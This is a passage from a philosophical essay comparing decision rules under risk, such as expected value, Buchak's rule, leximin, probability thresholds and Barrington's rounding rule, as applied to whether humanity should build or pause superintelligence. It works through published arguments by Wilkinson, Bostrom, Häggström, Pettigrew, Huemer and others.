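With extinction at stake, building dominates pausing only if the background uncertainty is enormous. In our example, a background of the same shape would need a standard deviation of about 116, more than the entire difference of 100 between extinction and a great future. The chooser must be more uncertain about the rest of the universe than about everything that could happen to humanity. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilization originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Someone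 who takes that estimate seriously might have enough background uncertainty if they think the universe may be full of other civilizations, but won't have nearly enough if they suspect that we are alone.

The shape of the distribution also matters. If the background follows a normal distribution, building never dominates pausing, however large the standard deviation. The tails of a normal distribution thin so quickly that the lowest totals nearly always involve human extinction, which is more likely if we build.

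Tarsney accepts that the argument is weaker when an option's advantage comes from a tiny probability of an extreme payoff. He considers this a strength, because it lets people turn down such gambles even when they have higher expected value. But it means the argument couldn't be used to require a large sacrifice for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk.

More fundamentally, the argument doesn't apply to someone who cares about the survival of humanity in particular, because to them a thriving civilization in another galaxy doesn't make up for extinction here.

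Russell also shows that the usual definition of stochastic dominance goes wrong when people can't rank some outcomes. To adapt his example about coffee shops, suppose we can't rank a free but poor future against a rich but unfree one, though a free and rich future is better than either.

| | Free and rich | Free but poor | Rich but unfree | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
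| Second plan | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

For each outcome, the second plan is at least as likely as the first to do at least that well, so it dominates by the usual definition. Yet it carries a one-in-three risk of extinction, and the first plan carries none. Russell repairs the definition by also comparing the chances of reaching *sets* of outcomes. The first plan is certain to yield one of the three futures without extinction and the second isn't, so the second no longer dominates.

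### Do choices elsewhere pool the risk?

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that other people's decisions can serve as the repetitions that a one-off choice lacks. His argument depends on *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an option by what you should expect if you learn you chose it, including things your choice doesn't cause.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because people who do so almost always find the million. Its main rival, causal decision theory, recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already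 inside.

Wilkinson then argues as follows:

1. The universe contains a vast number of agents who think somewhat as you do and face similar moral choices.
2. If you take a gamble, that is evidence that many of them will take theirs, and likewise if you play safe.
3. Morally, benefits and harms count equally wherever they happen, and they add up.
4. So under evidential decision theory you are in effect choosing between a very large number of gambles and the same number of safe options.
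5. By the law of large numbers, the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly produce the better total.

A risk-averse person should therefore choose as if they were maximising expected value, even if they will never face another decision like this one.

Wilkinson recognises that with finitely many agents his argument doesn't cover every attitude to risk, and the numbers needed can be large. One of his examples compares saving one life for certain with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. He says 1,000 repetitions are enough to make the gamble preferable both for someone whose utility is the square root of the lives saved and for someone who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². That is true of the first person, but the second needs about 16,500. With any finite number of agents, maximin and stochastic leximin still favour the safe option.

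If there are infinitely many such agents, as several leading theories of cosmology imply, the total value is infinite either way, so Wilkinson compares the two outcomes within larger and larger regions of space and time. By that comparison, the gambles with the higher expected value are certain to produce the better outcome. Even someone who follows leximin prefers a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain.

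But nobody can be sure that the universe contains infinitely many such agents. Wilkinson replies that even a modest chance is enough, because a chance of an infinite gain outweighs a finite loss for anyone without an extreme attitude to risk. Someone who follows stochastic leximin does have an extreme attitude to risk. If there is any chance that the number of agents is finite, the gamble can carry a higher risk of the worst total, and they will refuse it.

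His assumptions are also harder to accept when the stakes include extinction, because the other agents would have to be entire civilizations deciding whether to build advanced AI. If 1,000 of them built it and each had an independent 30 percent chance of failure, about 700 would have great futures. In our example, those futures would almost certainly be worth more in total than the modest futures of the roughly 950 that would have survived if all 1,000 had paused.

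But the failures might not be independent. Wilkinson allows for some dependence if it fades to nothing as the agents get further apart. That is reasonable for a rescue at sea, but the difficulty of alignment may depend on general facts about intelligence, which are the same in every galaxy. If the 30 percent mostly reflects our uncertainty about those facts, either most of the 1,000 civilizations will succeed or most will fail. Adding more civilizations then only raises the stakes, as in Zhao's example where one coin toss settles 100 bets.

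The version of Wilkinson's argument that allows for dependence also requires a limit on the variance of each gamble's possible values. Wilkinson says this is guaranteed for decisions with limited stakes, but decisions about extinction don't have limited stakes. His paper *The unexpected value of the future* even argues that the value of the future resembles a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that it has no expected value. The average of 1,000 independent draws from a Cauchy distribution is just as unpredictable as a single draw, so pooling doesn't reduce the risk. The paper also gives an argument for risk aversion in moral decisions.

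Many philosophers reject evidential decision theory. Wilkinson says that readers who find it absurd to ignore risk can treat his result as an argument against the theory.

### Which kind of singularity does leximin need?

The argument from singularity works only if the choice about AI is unpooled, meaning that good luck elsewhere can't reliably make up for extinction here. If it could, averaging would support expected value even if humanity chose only once. The choice seems to be unpooled for someone who cares mainly about humanity, or who expects alignment to succeed or fail everywhere together. But this removes only the long-run defence of expected value, and doesn't refute the four axioms or moderate rules like Buchak's.

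People who say that we get only one try at superintelligence usually mean that some step towards it couldn't be undone, and they are probably right. That is a reason to learn as much as possible beforehand and to keep the ability to stop, but it doesn't follow that no benefit could justify taking the step. Surgeons can't undo an amputation, but they still weigh the risks of operating against the risks of waiting and how well the patient could live afterwards.

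## What do the lexical rules advise when building and pausing can both end in extinction?

In the build-or-pause example, state-by-state leximin favours building and stochastic leximin favours pausing. To see how much each verdict depends on the actual danger, we can keep the payoffs fixed and change the probabilities. The first column below lists the probabilities in the same order as before: alignment fails, another catastrophe strikes if humanity waits, and neither happens.

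| Probabilities | Expected value | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | State-by-state leximin | Stochastic leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.05, 0.65 | Build (70 to 57) | Pause (54 to 49) | Build | Pause |
| 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | Pause (57 to 6) | Pause (54 to 0.4) | Build | Pause |
| 0.0501, 0.05, 0.8999 | Build (95 to 57) | Build (90 to 54) | Build | Pause |

In the second row, building ends in extinction 94 percent of the time, but state-by-state leximin still favours it because the payoffs haven't changed. Someone who follows the rule accepts an extra 89 percentage points of extinction risk for a great future that will almost certainly never arrive. A defender can restrict the rule to people who have no idea how likely the states are, but then it stops applying as soon as the chooser learns that alignment is more likely to fail than to work. Anyone who knows enough about AI to worry about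 it can probably make that kind of judgment.

In the third row, pausing lowers the risk of extinction from 5.01 percent to 5 percent. Stochastic leximin favours pausing, even though its expected value is about 38 units lower than that of building. Someone who maximises expected value could also pause here, but only if the drop from a modest future to extinction were about 9,500 times as large as the step from a modest future to a great one. That person would still build if the difference in risk were small enough, whereas a follower of stochastic leximin would pause however small the difference was. The Lexi-Pessimist Pump exploits this feature of the rule.

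Both rules therefore fail, one because it ignores an enormous difference in the risk of extinction, and the other because it lets a tiny difference override every other consideration. Using each rule only where it works wouldn't fix this. We would first have to say how large a difference in risk must be to outweigh a better future, and if we could say that, we wouldn't need either rule.

Stochastic leximin doesn't inherently favour pausing, either. It would favour building if the chance of alignment failure fell to 4.99 percent, even if success led to a future worth 1 instead of 100.

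### What breaks the tie

According to the argument from singularity, the worst case should come first because nobody can recover from it. That makes the choice clear when only one option risks an irreversible loss. But building and pausing both risk extinction, which is equally final either way, so putting the worst case first doesn't favor either option.

State-by-state leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, 100 and 60. People survive in both and may be able to choose again, so the finality of extinction can't explain why this comparison should decide between building and pausing. One could just as well put the worst case first and break ties by expected value. That rule gives the worst case the same priority as state-by-state leximin does, and in the second row of the table it favours pausing.

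A defender of stochastic leximin will deny that there is a tie, because a 30 percent chance of extinction is worse than a 5 percent chance. This is reasonable for a one-off choice, as Peirce's cards show. But the defender must also explain why the chance of extinction should count in such a choice while the chance of a great future counts for nothing unless the risks are equal. A great future might also be available only once, and a pause that became permanent would forgo it.

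### Better measurement, fewer ties

Stochastic leximin's ranking depends on how good the future would be only when the options' extinction risks are exactly equal. Suppose building has a 5.01 percent risk of extinction and pausing has a 5 percent risk. If officials round to the nearest whole percent, the risks are tied, and the rule favours building because building has no chance of leading to a modest future. If they record two decimal places, the rule favours pausing.

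If two risks could fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, records in whole percentages would tie for about one pair in 100. Records to four decimal places would tie for about one pair in a million. So as measurement improves, the quality of the future matters less and less. A health ministry choosing between two sites for a hospital would have to ask which one made human extinction less likely, perhaps by a trillionth, before it considered the patients. (Deliberate rounding would bring back the ties, but it needs a justification of its own.)

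Real estimates of AI risk are also far too rough for such comparisons. If another month of research moved both estimates by about a percentage point at random, there would be an almost even chance that the order of 5.01 and 5 percent would reverse. A small revision can also change which option has the higher expected value, but only when the two are nearly equal. If pausing carries a 5 percent risk, this switch happens at a 43 percent chance of alignment failure, where building and pausing both have an expected value of 57. At the point where stochastic leximin switches, their expected values differ by 38 units.

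### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also accepts that neither option is safe, but he weighs the dangers against the benefits. He thinks building superintelligence is like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, not like Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day, but the risk accumulates. The operation might kill them at once or give them many more years. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing.

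Bostrom's analysis is *person-affecting*, here meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction is then bad because it kills everyone alive, not because it prevents future generations. Most of those alive would otherwise die within several decades.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, their risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, roughly 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

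(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 1 − 40/1,400. That is about 97.1 percent, so Bostrom's figure of 97 percent is correct. It depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

We can put the same choice to other rules, treating the 40 and 1,400 years as fixed amounts.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk of launching, if the alternative is never |
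|---|---|
| Expected years of life | 97% |
| Expected utility with mild risk aversion (γ = 0.26) | 93% |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 83% |
| Maximin or either version of leximin | 0 |

The second row uses a utility function from Bostrom's risk-averse models, in which a life of x years has a utility of x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ). A higher γ means more aversion to risk, and 0.26 is a typical value from studies of how people value longer lives. His full version also discounts future years by 3 percent annually and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. Adding risk aversion to this model makes an immediate launch the best choice in fewer cases and lengthens the best delays. An alternative utility function gives broadly similar launch dates.

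Bostrom concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture", but the highest value he tries for the risk-aversion parameter γ is 0.35. In the simple model, a γ of 0.9 would lower the acceptable risk to about 30 percent. At a γ of 1, immediate death becomes infinitely bad, and the agent refuses to launch now, however small the risk. His results therefore hold for mildly risk-averse people, but they don't cover the attitudes that draw people to leximin.

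### Waiting for a safer operation

The 97 percent figure answers the question of whether to launch now or never. A patient might instead wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom's next model allows for this. Let m₀ be the annual rate at which people die before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. People then have the highest life expectancy if the launch takes place once the risk has fallen to

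(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk by 5 percent of its current level each year, r is about 0.051 and the threshold is about 32 percent. A launch that starts with a 50 percent risk should wait almost nine years. Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 774, even after allowing for the people who die in the meantime. Being able to wait therefore lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 32 percent.

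Bostrom expects research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study that system directly. In many of his more detailed models, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He warns that a pause could backfire, for example by driving development underground or by becoming permanent.

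He also argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off shortens the best delay, because the old and the sick have less to lose from a failed launch and are less likely to survive a long wait. Absolute priority for the people with the worst prospects would presumably favour even more haste, since somebody with a week to live risks almost nothing. Putting the worst-off people first can therefore favour launching, even though putting the worst outcome first favours delay.

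### Häggström's objections

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations and measures well-being instead of asking what people want. He thinks the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't name even 1 percent. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

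Bostrom's paper does say that it leaves future generations for later work and doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions others may act on. Bostrom told other readers who raised similar objections that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it might form part of a more plausible view and was worth examining separately. He also pointed out that several of his earlier papers had examined the opposite view, which counts everyone who might ever live, on its own.

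The person-affecting view leaves out whether humanity continues. Bostrom says in a footnote to the paper that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. The simplest model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, after which the rest live for 1,400 years. The second is horrifying, but the first is even worse for anyone who cares whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied to this objection that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to progress.

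Häggström is right that the omission of future generations matters, and we can estimate how much. Suppose we care only about whether humanity survives. We can then replace the 2.5 percent annual rate of individual deaths with an annual rate of extinction from other causes, h, say 0.1 percent. If a successful launch would end those other risks, the chance of extinction is lowest when the launch takes place once its own risk has fallen to

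h / (h + r),

or about 1.9 percent. Starting from a 30 percent risk, with the same rate of progress in safety, humanity should wait about 54 years, and its total risk of extinction is then about 7 percent. In Bostrom's model the same starting risk is already below the threshold, so it would favour launching at once.

Stochastic leximin recommends the 54-year wait because it minimises the risk of extinction. But someone who maximises expected value and thinks that nearly all the value at stake lies in future generations would choose almost the same date. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper on delayed technology found that very long delays could be best from that point of view. The difference comes from how much future generations count, which doesn't depend on a lexical rule or on how often humanity makes the choice.

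### If something is worse than extinction

So far extinction has been the worst outcome considered, but people might instead survive for a very long time in misery. Suppose that would be worse than extinction, and that building carries a 30 percent risk of extinction and a 0.01 percent risk of lasting misery, while pausing carries risks of 5 percent and 0.02 percent. Pausing could carry more risk of misery because, as Bostrom warns, the powers needed to enforce a pause might push the world towards totalitarianism. Stochastic leximin then favours building, even though building adds 25 percentage points of extinction risk and lowers the risk of misery by only 0.01 percentage points.

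If there were also a way to end humanity painlessly and with certainty, maximin and both versions of leximin would rank it above both building and pausing, because it would rule out the worst outcome. Someone who thinks survival should come first could instead give lexical priority to avoiding extinction. But that rule would rank a guaranteed billion years of misery above a wonderful future with a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction.

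In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) reaches a similarly disturbing conclusion without a lexical rule. He imagines a donor choosing between doing nothing, giving to a Happy Future Fund that tries to secure a long and happy future, and giving to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards humanity's painless extinction. The donor judges each future by its total pleasure and pain. One unit is a year of extremely happy life, so 10 billion people living this way for a billion years are worth 10^19 units.

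| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Change with Quiet End | Change with Happy Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | −2ε | +3ε |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | Almost 1 | −2ε | +2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | +6ε | −6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | −2ε | +ε |

Here ε is 1 in 10 billion. The Happy Future Fund slightly raises the chance of a long miserable future, because it may make the future long without making it happy. The fund still has the higher expected value, because it adds three times as much to the chance of the best future as to the chance of the worst.

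Suppose the donor follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^1.5. Because the best future has only a one-in-a-million chance to begin with, a small increase in that chance counts for a thousandth as much as an equal increase in the chance of the worst future. The fund's extra ε chance of misery therefore easily outweighs its extra 3ε chance of happiness. The donor ranks the fund below doing nothing, and doing nothing below the Quiet End Foundation.

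Pettigrew says this ranking holds for any exponent above 1.5, but with his numbers an exponent of about 1.08 is enough. That is very mild risk aversion, since someone with that exponent would exchange an even chance of $100 for a certain $47.

Pettigrew extends the argument to donors who aren't risk-averse themselves. He imagines the leader of eight roped hikers, who must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section where one fall would injure everyone. Five would continue and three would go back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when our choices could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Many future people will probably be risk-averse too, so perhaps everybody should support the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend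 hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he says that many will see the result as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, and he remains agnostic.

One option is to reject the assumption about value. If art and science make a happy future better in a way that nothing in a miserable future matches, the best outcome may be good enough to outweigh the added risk of the worst. Pettigrew considers this but finds such adjustments a little ad hoc. Another option is to reject Buchak's rule, though Pettigrew defends it.

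Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object to using other people's attitudes to risk. They argue that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the intuition about the hikers more naturally. They don't claim that this duty exists, only that it fits popular intuitions better than giving extra weight to the cautious. For example, the duty allows a doctor to perform a risky operation on a consenting patient, even if the doctor doesn't know how cautious the patient is.

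Their next objection is that our choices can determine which attitudes future people have. Suppose you can have a child in your twenties who will be risk-averse and has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or you can wait and have a different child in your thirties who will love risk and is certain to have a satisfactory life. By the first child's standards you should have waited, and by the second child's you should have had the first child. If you must follow the attitudes of whoever will exist, you choose wrongly either way.

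Their most practical reply is that a donor who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If the risk of misery falls by a given amount, everyone should prefer that the chance of a good future rises by that amount, rather than the chance of extinction. A painless end is also unrealistic, since people are unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, and attempts to hasten extinction through war or dangerous technology could leave survivors worse off. This seems right, and it matters for stochastic leximin, which would oppose hastening extinction if doing so made misery more likely.

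Pettigrew's conclusion also depends on his probabilities more than he acknowledges. He assumes that a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of a miserable future by a fifth but the chance of a happy one by only a fiftieth of 1 percent. He calls these numbers speculative, but nothing about painless extinction suggests it would prevent misery so selectively. If the donation instead reduced the chance of every kind of survival in the same proportion, the loss of ordinary, fairly good futures would outweigh everything else, and the moderately risk-averse donor would do nothing. A donor who followed stochastic leximin would still prefer donating to doing nothing, because the donation would still lower the chance of misery, by about six parts in 10^19.

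## Can priority for the worst case be limited?

Stochastic leximin produces its worst recommendations when two options differ only slightly in extinction risk. Someone who wants to avoid those recommendations but keep the priority for the worst case could add a *threshold*. Suppose a government treats any extinction risk of up to 1 percent as zero, otherwise prefers the option with the lower risk, and breaks ties by expected value. It would refuse to give up 5 units to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. In the original build-or-pause example it would still pause, because both risks are above 1 percent and pausing has the lower one.

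The threshold makes no difference when both risks are above it. If building carries a 5.01 percent risk and pausing carries 5 percent, the government must still pause, however much it gives up. It would also give up almost anything to cut a risk from 1.0001 percent to 1 percent, but only about 0.00006 units to cut it from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every theory with a lexical priority faces a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If any chance of extinction triggers the priority, the priority determines nearly every decision, as it does under stochastic leximin. If only certain extinction triggers it, the priority is useless, since a good enough future could justify a 99 percent risk of extinction. A probability threshold avoids both extremes, but Huemer thinks it leads to a paradox.

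### Ten small risks

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, apply a version of the paradox to the view that it is always wrong to kill the innocent. In their example, a skier will cause several deaths unless somebody shoots the skier first, but nobody is sure whether the skier is doing it on purpose. On a threshold view, shooting is permissible if the probability that the skier is innocent is below some threshold. With two such skiers, each one's probability of innocence can be just below the threshold while the probability that at least one is innocent is above it. It is then permissible to shoot each skier but not to shoot both.

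Extinction risks add up in the same way. Suppose developers propose ten AI releases, each with large benefits and an independent 0.5 percent risk of extinction. Each risk is below the threshold, so the government approves all ten. The chance that at least one of them ends in extinction is

1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9 percent. The first two releases together carry a risk of 0.9975 percent, and the third brings the total to 1.49 percent. If the developers had proposed all ten as one package, and refusing it carried no risk, the government would have had to refuse.

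Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. Under this principle, if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both. They don't exclude the releases, because no release makes another one more dangerous.

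Thresholds also create problems for reasons in favour of acting. Huemer imagines a donor who thinks a good enough chance of producing a masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief. Two struggling artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance just below the donor's threshold. On the donor's view, supporting either artist is then a mistake, but supporting both is required. Similarly, if priority went only to measures that cut extinction risk by at least 1 percentage point, two measures that each cut it by 0.6 points would have priority together but not separately.

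One could instead limit the risk to each person. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random and killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10 percent per person would let him destroy a city but not shoot the man. This change also wouldn't help with extinction, because every person alive faces the full 4.9 percent risk.

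### Counting the whole plan

A more direct reply is to apply the threshold to a whole plan. The government could then approve two of the releases but not a third. This satisfies Huemer's principle, because whether the third release is appropriate now depends on whether the other two go ahead.

Huemer replies that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose the threshold for punishing an innocent person is 1 percent, and courts are so careful that each convicted defendant has a 0.001 percent chance of being innocent. After a million convictions, they will probably have punished about ten innocent people, and the chance that they have punished at least one is far above the threshold.

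That objection is weaker when the threshold concerns extinction. People accept that courts will make some mistakes, but they would hardly accept a policy that made extinction nearly certain. However, a long enough plan exceeds any threshold. If other hazards carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year regardless of policy, every plan that covers eleven years or more exceeds a 1 percent threshold. The government must then minimise extinction risk no matter what else it sacrifices, as under stochastic leximin. It could count only the risk that its own plan adds, but it would still have to define where one plan ends and the next begins.

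The rule would also have to specify whose risks count. Huemer points out that a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need stronger evidence in the next trial than a juror who hasn't. If ten AI companies each take one independent 0.9 percent risk and count only their own, each could stay within the limit even though the combined risk is about 8.6 percent. If they count each other's risks, a careful company may have to stop because a reckless one has already used up the allowed risk.

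Risks that humanity has already survived create another difficulty. Suppose the government knows that all ten releases are coming and counts only the risks still ahead. At the ninth release, it will approve the last two, since their combined risk is less than 1 percent. At the eighth, it foresees those approvals and refuses, because a third would bring the total to 1.49 percent. It refuses the first seven for the same reason. It approves only the last two, even if the first two would have done far more good. If it also counts past risks, it can choose the best two, but it must then refuse a later release because of dangers that are already over.

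The whole-plan reply therefore treats AI releases as a series. That makes sense, since developers and governments face these decisions in stages, but it fits badly with the argument from singularity. Someone who thinks a civilization-ending choice should be judged on its own can't reject the third release because of the two before it. Judging each release separately leaves them with Smith and Jackson's paradox, but if they judge the series instead, they can no longer argue that the choice is unrepeated. They can still point out that extinction is irreversible, but that doesn't explain why the limit for a plan should be 1 percent, or why no benefit could justify exceeding it.

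### Which risks are small enough to ignore?

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk, using some overlooked ideas from decision theory. Martin Smith explains two of them in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. The first is to give each outcome several utilities, as in the two-number version of stochastic leximin. Suppose a doctor must choose between a medicine with a 20 percent chance of killing the patient and one with a 1 percent chance. If death simply had infinite disutility, both medicines would be infinitely bad, and the doctor would have no reason to choose the safer one. A separate utility for survival lets the doctor compare the risks.

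The second idea is to ignore an outcome if its probability is low enough. Lee-Stronach allows this threshold to vary with the moral stakes and with the time and money available for the decision. Ignoring extinction is more drastic than denying it priority. A government that ignored a 0.9 percent risk of extinction would give up nothing to remove it, although in a future worth 60 units that risk carries an expected loss of 0.54 units.

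This approach also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In an example from Martin Smith, you want to give a friend a painkiller from a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of which are deadly. Suppose you may ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5 million. The chance of killing your friend is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each deadly pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only 1 in 10 million, so you may ignore all ten.

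We might group outcomes that are equally bad. But if the first deadly pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on, the outcomes are no longer equally bad, and we may again ignore them all. We would then be permitted to hand over a pill when more lives are at stake, but not when fewer are. And if we treat all 10 million pills as separate outcomes, every outcome is below the threshold and we have nothing left to base a decision on.

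Lee-Stronach avoids this last result by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. If we count each pill as a separate outcome, all the outcomes are equally likely and we may not ignore any of them. But if we group the harmless pills into one outcome, the deadly ones become negligible again.

Martin Smith's own solution uses a different idea of risk, on which a risk is low if its outcome would need a lot of explanation. If a sober driver has a fatal accident on a short trip in a working car, something unusual must have happened, such as brake failure. Drawing a deadly pill from the pile needs no such explanation, even if we consider the deadly pills one at a time. So you may ignore the risk of the drive but not the risk from the pills.

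But this brings back the original problem for risks that depend on pure chance. If drawing one particular ticket in a trillion-ticket lottery would end humanity, that draw would need no special explanation. So the government couldn't ignore the ticket and would pay almost anything to have it removed.

For extinction, a simpler solution is to apply the threshold to the total probability of all outcomes at least as bad as extinction. Suppose a 30 percent risk of extinction consists of forty different ways that AI could kill everyone, each with a probability of 0.75 percent. Each is below a 1 percent threshold, but the total is 30 percent however we divide it. This also works for the pills, since the chance of causing at least one death is still 1 in a million.

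### Barrington's rounding rule

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a rule that neither ignores small probabilities nor lets small differences in risk decide. He designed it for AI systems that must obey absolute prohibitions, such as one against killing. It has four steps:

1. Give each outcome a number for how seriously it violates a duty. If one killing counts as −1, two count as −2.
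2. Calculate each option's expected violation, using the probabilities.
3. Round it to the nearest multiple of some number n, which depends on the context.
4. Choose the option with the smallest rounded violation, and break ties by expected value, without rounding.

A trip to the supermarket carries a very small risk of killing someone. Its expected violation rounds to zero, so the trip is permissible if its benefits outweigh the risk. The risk still counts in this last step because deaths are bad as well as wrong.

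To apply the rule to extinction, suppose certain extinction is a violation of −100 and scores are rounded to the nearest whole number. In the original example, building scores −30 and pausing scores −5, so the rule favours pausing. If the risks are instead 5.01 percent for building and 5 percent for pausing, both round to −5, and the rule favours building because its expected value is higher. This is a clear improvement on stochastic leximin and the threshold view. The rule still jumps between 5.49 and 5.51 percent, because they round to different numbers. Barrington accepts such jumps because without them benefits could always justify more risk, and the rule would be the same as maximising expected value.

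Barrington's rule also has the advantage of taking account of how many people are in danger. A view that ignores every probability below a certain level treats a tiny risk of killing one person the same as an equal risk of killing a billion. Barrington's rule may round the risk to one person down to zero but not the risk to a billion.

However, this makes it hard to choose n. With 8 billion people alive, rounding to the nearest percentage point of extinction risk means rounding to the nearest 80 million expected deaths, so anything below 40 million counts as no violation. If we instead round to the nearest expected death, only an extinction risk below 1 in 16 billion rounds to zero, and the rule is almost as strict as stochastic leximin.

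Small risks can also add up under this rule. Ten independent extinction risks of 0.4 percent each round to zero, but together they come to about 3.9 percent. In a note, Barrington suggests rounding more finely when the agent has already taken some risk. The verdict on one choice then depends on earlier choices, which is also the drawback of applying a threshold to a whole plan.

Barrington admits that his rule violates the *sure-thing principle*. Savage illustrates this principle with a businessman who would buy whoever won an election, and so should buy before it. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with one chamber loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

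| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew chamber 1 was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, and if a 1 percent risk of killing rounds to zero, he should pull the trigger when enough lives depend on it. Barrington thinks this makes sense because Ronnie is uncertain enough to be released from the duty, while the possible benefit still gives him a reason to act.

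Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that such violations are irrational. Barrington replies that they only show that the agent will bring about a worse outcome than necessary. People with absolute duties already accept this, because they don't judge acts only by their outcomes.

That is a fair reply when the agent gives up something valuable to respect a duty, but that isn't what happens in the Independence Money Pump. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that superintelligence is possible. If it is, building it carries a 30 percent risk of extinction and otherwise yields 100, while pausing yields 60 for certain. If it isn't, the future is worth 60 whatever anyone decides. An exploiter offers to bind the agent to a plan to build it for a fee of 0.05.

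| Plan | Risk of extinction | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the fee and build if possible | 0.3% | 60.10 |
| Pay the fee and build if possible | 0.3% | 60.05 |
| Refuse the fee and pause | 0 | 60.00 |

All three risks round to zero, so a government that follows the rule prefers the first plan. But it knows that if superintelligence turns out to be possible, it will face a risk of 30 percent and pause. It therefore pays the fee to stop itself from pausing, and ends up 0.05 units worse off in every state than if it had refused the fee and built anyway. The payment doesn't spare anyone or reduce the risk, so no duty can justify it.

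A government with a 1 percent threshold also ends up with a sure loss. A government that follows stochastic leximin avoids this by planning to pause from the start, so limiting the priority for the worst case means giving up that protection.

### From AI systems to societies

Some of Barrington's reasons for absolute prohibitions also apply to societies. He argues that if an AI system plans to kill millions of people, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than a good reason. Likewise, if officials calculate that a 30 percent risk of extinction is worth taking, there is a good chance they have made a mistake. This is a reason for limits that officials can't override with a calculation, and it would hold even if they faced the choice every year.

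Barrington's suggestions for training could also apply to developers. He would penalise the system for prescribing a painkiller with a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, even if the patient survives, because the prescription is reckless. A society could likewise punish a developer for a reckless release that happened to go well. Barrington also describes a system with two parts, one that looks for the best action and another that can only veto. A regulator with the power to block developers' plans would have a role similar to the second part's.

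But his rule relies on the difference between killing people and failing to save them. An AI system with a duty not to kill can always fulfil it by refusing to act. If a society followed this version of the rule, extinction by its own AI would be a violation, but extinction by a pandemic during a pause would not. The society would then have to pause even if pausing carried a 90 percent risk of extinction and building AI carried a 30 percent risk. A society that cares about survival has to count both kinds of extinction, and then no option is guaranteed to avoid a violation.

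### Bounded utility

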